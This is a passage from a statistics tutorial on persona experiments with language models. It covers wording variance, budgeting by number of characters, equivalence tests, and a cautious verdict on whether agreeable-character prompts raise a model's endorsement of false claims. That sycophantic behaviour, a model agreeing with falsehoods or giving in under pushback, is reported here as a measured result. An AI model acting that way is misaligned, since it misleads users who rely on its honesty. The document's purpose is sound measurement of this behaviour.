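The variation among wordings can be large. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses, without changing its meaning, changed a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference.

This also affects how to spend a fixed budget. The six differences have a variance of 6² = 36. Chance variation in 200 answers per prompt accounts for about 22.5 of this, leaving 13.5 for real differences among the characters. (This is approximate, partly because both prompts in a pair received the same claims.) With k characters and n claims each, the standard error of the average is about

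√((13.5 + 4,495/n)/k)

where 4,495 is the variance from a single answer under each prompt, in squared percentage points.

| Characters | Claims each | Answers per condition | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | ±6.3 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 | ±4.2 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | ±4.3 |

Using 24 characters improves the estimate almost as much as collecting ten times as many answers. With only six characters, even an unlimited number of claims would leave a margin of about 3.9 points.

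Shah and colleagues did much better on this point, because each of their 275 characters counted as one observation. But they measured only agreeableness and had no tone-only condition. They also detected agreement by matching keywords and patterns, and a friendly phrase such as "I see your point" might affect the matching.

However, adding more wordings doesn't help if they all share a confound. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose materials mainly to ensure that the effect occurs for the hypothesised reason. He says five to ten well-chosen examples can be enough, and that researchers should show the result for each one. One study he reanalysed asked whether people think it more acceptable to reveal a secret when the act behind it was intentional. Nearly half of its 20 scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a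 man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to help the man who was harming himself rather than punish him.

The researcher rereads the gardener prompt with the same scrutiny and finds the phrase "takes people at their word", which comes close to an instruction to believe the user. Without the gardener, the average falls to 5.6 ± 6.8 points, an interval that includes zero. The researcher noticed the phrase only after seeing the results, so it would be wrong to drop the gardener without saying so. The report should give the average with and without the gardener, and a replication should use a better prompt.

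### Showing that a trait did not change

The changes in conscientiousness and openness were small, and neither was statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect a change, so these results do not show that the traits stayed the same. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

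An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The researcher first has to decide how large that is, which sets the test's margin, and one good way is to work back from the outcome. Suppose a pilot changed each of the other traits directly, and none moved endorsement by more than 5 percentage points per point on the trait scale. If the researcher is willing to ignore a confound of up to 2 percentage points, the margin is 2/5 = 0.4 points on the trait scale.

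The usual procedure is called *two one-sided tests*. One test asks whether the change is reliably above −0.4, and the other whether it is reliably below +0.4:

t_lower = (M + 0.4)/SE and t_upper = (M − 0.4)/SE

M is the average change and SE is its standard error, again with the character as the unit of analysis. With six characters, t_lower must be above 2.015 and t_upper below −2.015. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.4 and +0.4. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

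| | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| SD across characters | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 95% interval | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.12 to 0.72 |
| t_lower, t_upper | 6.1, −3.7 | 4.3, −0.6 |
| 90% interval | −0.06 to 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.63 |
| Verdict | no change large enough to matter | undetermined |

Both 95% intervals include zero, so an ordinary significance test would not detect a change in either trait. Only openness passes the equivalence test. Conscientiousness may have risen by as much as 0.63 points, so the researcher can't list it as unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and only six characters, the 90% interval extends about 0.33 points on either side of the average change, so a margin of 0.3 would have been impossible to meet even if that average had been zero. This is worth checking before the main experiment.

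*Are You Sure You're Sure?* contains a real example of both verdicts. Moving a formatting instruction raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B gave in by 0.7 points on open-ended questions and lowered it by 7.8 points on multiple-choice questions. Neither change was significant. Using a margin of 4.5 points set in advance, the researchers could confirm that there was no meaningful effect on the open-ended questions, but they called the multiple-choice result unresolved.

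*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that in samples this large even effects far too small to matter become statistically significant. A trait can therefore show a statistically significant difference and still pass an equivalence test.

Researchers need to justify the margin they choose, but Riesthuis, reviewing studies that used a related kind of test, found that many didn't justify their smallest effect of interest properly and that some chose it after collecting the data. A better example is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models that had performed about equally well. It set a margin of 5 percentage points because the gaps between better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points, then repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. In this section's experiment, openness would also pass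 with a margin of 0.3, and conscientiousness would fail even with 0.5.

Researchers who didn't set an equivalence margin in advance can still report the smallest margin their data would pass, which here is 0.26 for openness and 0.63 for conscientiousness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. Readers can use these bounds to see which effects the data rule out, but the bounds don't establish equivalence, because any data set will pass a wide enough margin.

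### The verdict

The two traits that clearly moved, extraversion and neuroticism, could explain most of the 7 percentage points. Part of their movement came from the friendly tone, which both sets of prompts shared. Suppose the friendly-tone prompts raised extraversion by 0.6 scale points and lowered neuroticism by 0.3. The agreeable prompts then differ from them by 0.5 scale points on extraversion and 0.6 on neuroticism. The largest effect the pilot found for any trait was 5 percentage points of endorsement per scale point. At that rate, these differences could contribute 2.5 and 3 percentage points, or 5.5 of the 7. The true contribution may be much smaller, but this experiment can't show that it is.

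The data license this sentence:

In this model, six prompts describing agreeable characters raised endorsement of false claims by 18 percentage points over matched baselines, and by 7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 13.3) over prompts that changed only the tone. But the agreeable-character prompts also raised extraversion and lowered neuroticism.

They do not license this one:

> Agreeableness makes language models endorse false claims.

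The first sentence is an induction claim, and the second is a trait claim extended to all models. The main comparison met its pass mark, but the spillover check did not, and whether the interval includes zero depends on one doubtful prompt. The researcher also tested only one model.

The next experiment should use about 24 characters and describe them more carefully. Some agreeable characters could be quiet people who worry a lot, and the matching friendly-tone prompts should include the same details. If extraversion and neuroticism then stay within the margin and the 7 points remain, the trait claim becomes much more credible for this model.

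### A reporting checklist

Batzner and colleagues offer a checklist for persona studies that covers the task, the population, the source of the personas and the availability of data and code. It was designed mainly for simulated users and doesn't ask whether a persona changed only the intended trait. An experiment like this one should also report:

1. The definition of the trait, the rival explanations, the pass marks and the main comparison, with the date on which the researcher fixed them.
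2. Every prompt in full, and how many others the researcher tried and abandoned.
3. The exact model version, the sampling settings and the dates of the runs.
4. How the researcher validated the judge, and its ratings of every trait in every condition, including the checks that failed.
5. The outcome for every condition and every wording, as well as the averages.
6. The unit of analysis, the number of units and the interval calculated from them.
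7. For every claim that something did not change, the margin, the reason for it and the 90% interval.
8. The number of refusals and unusable answers in each condition, and how the analysis treated them.
9. Any analysis that the researcher added after seeing the results, labelled as exploratory.
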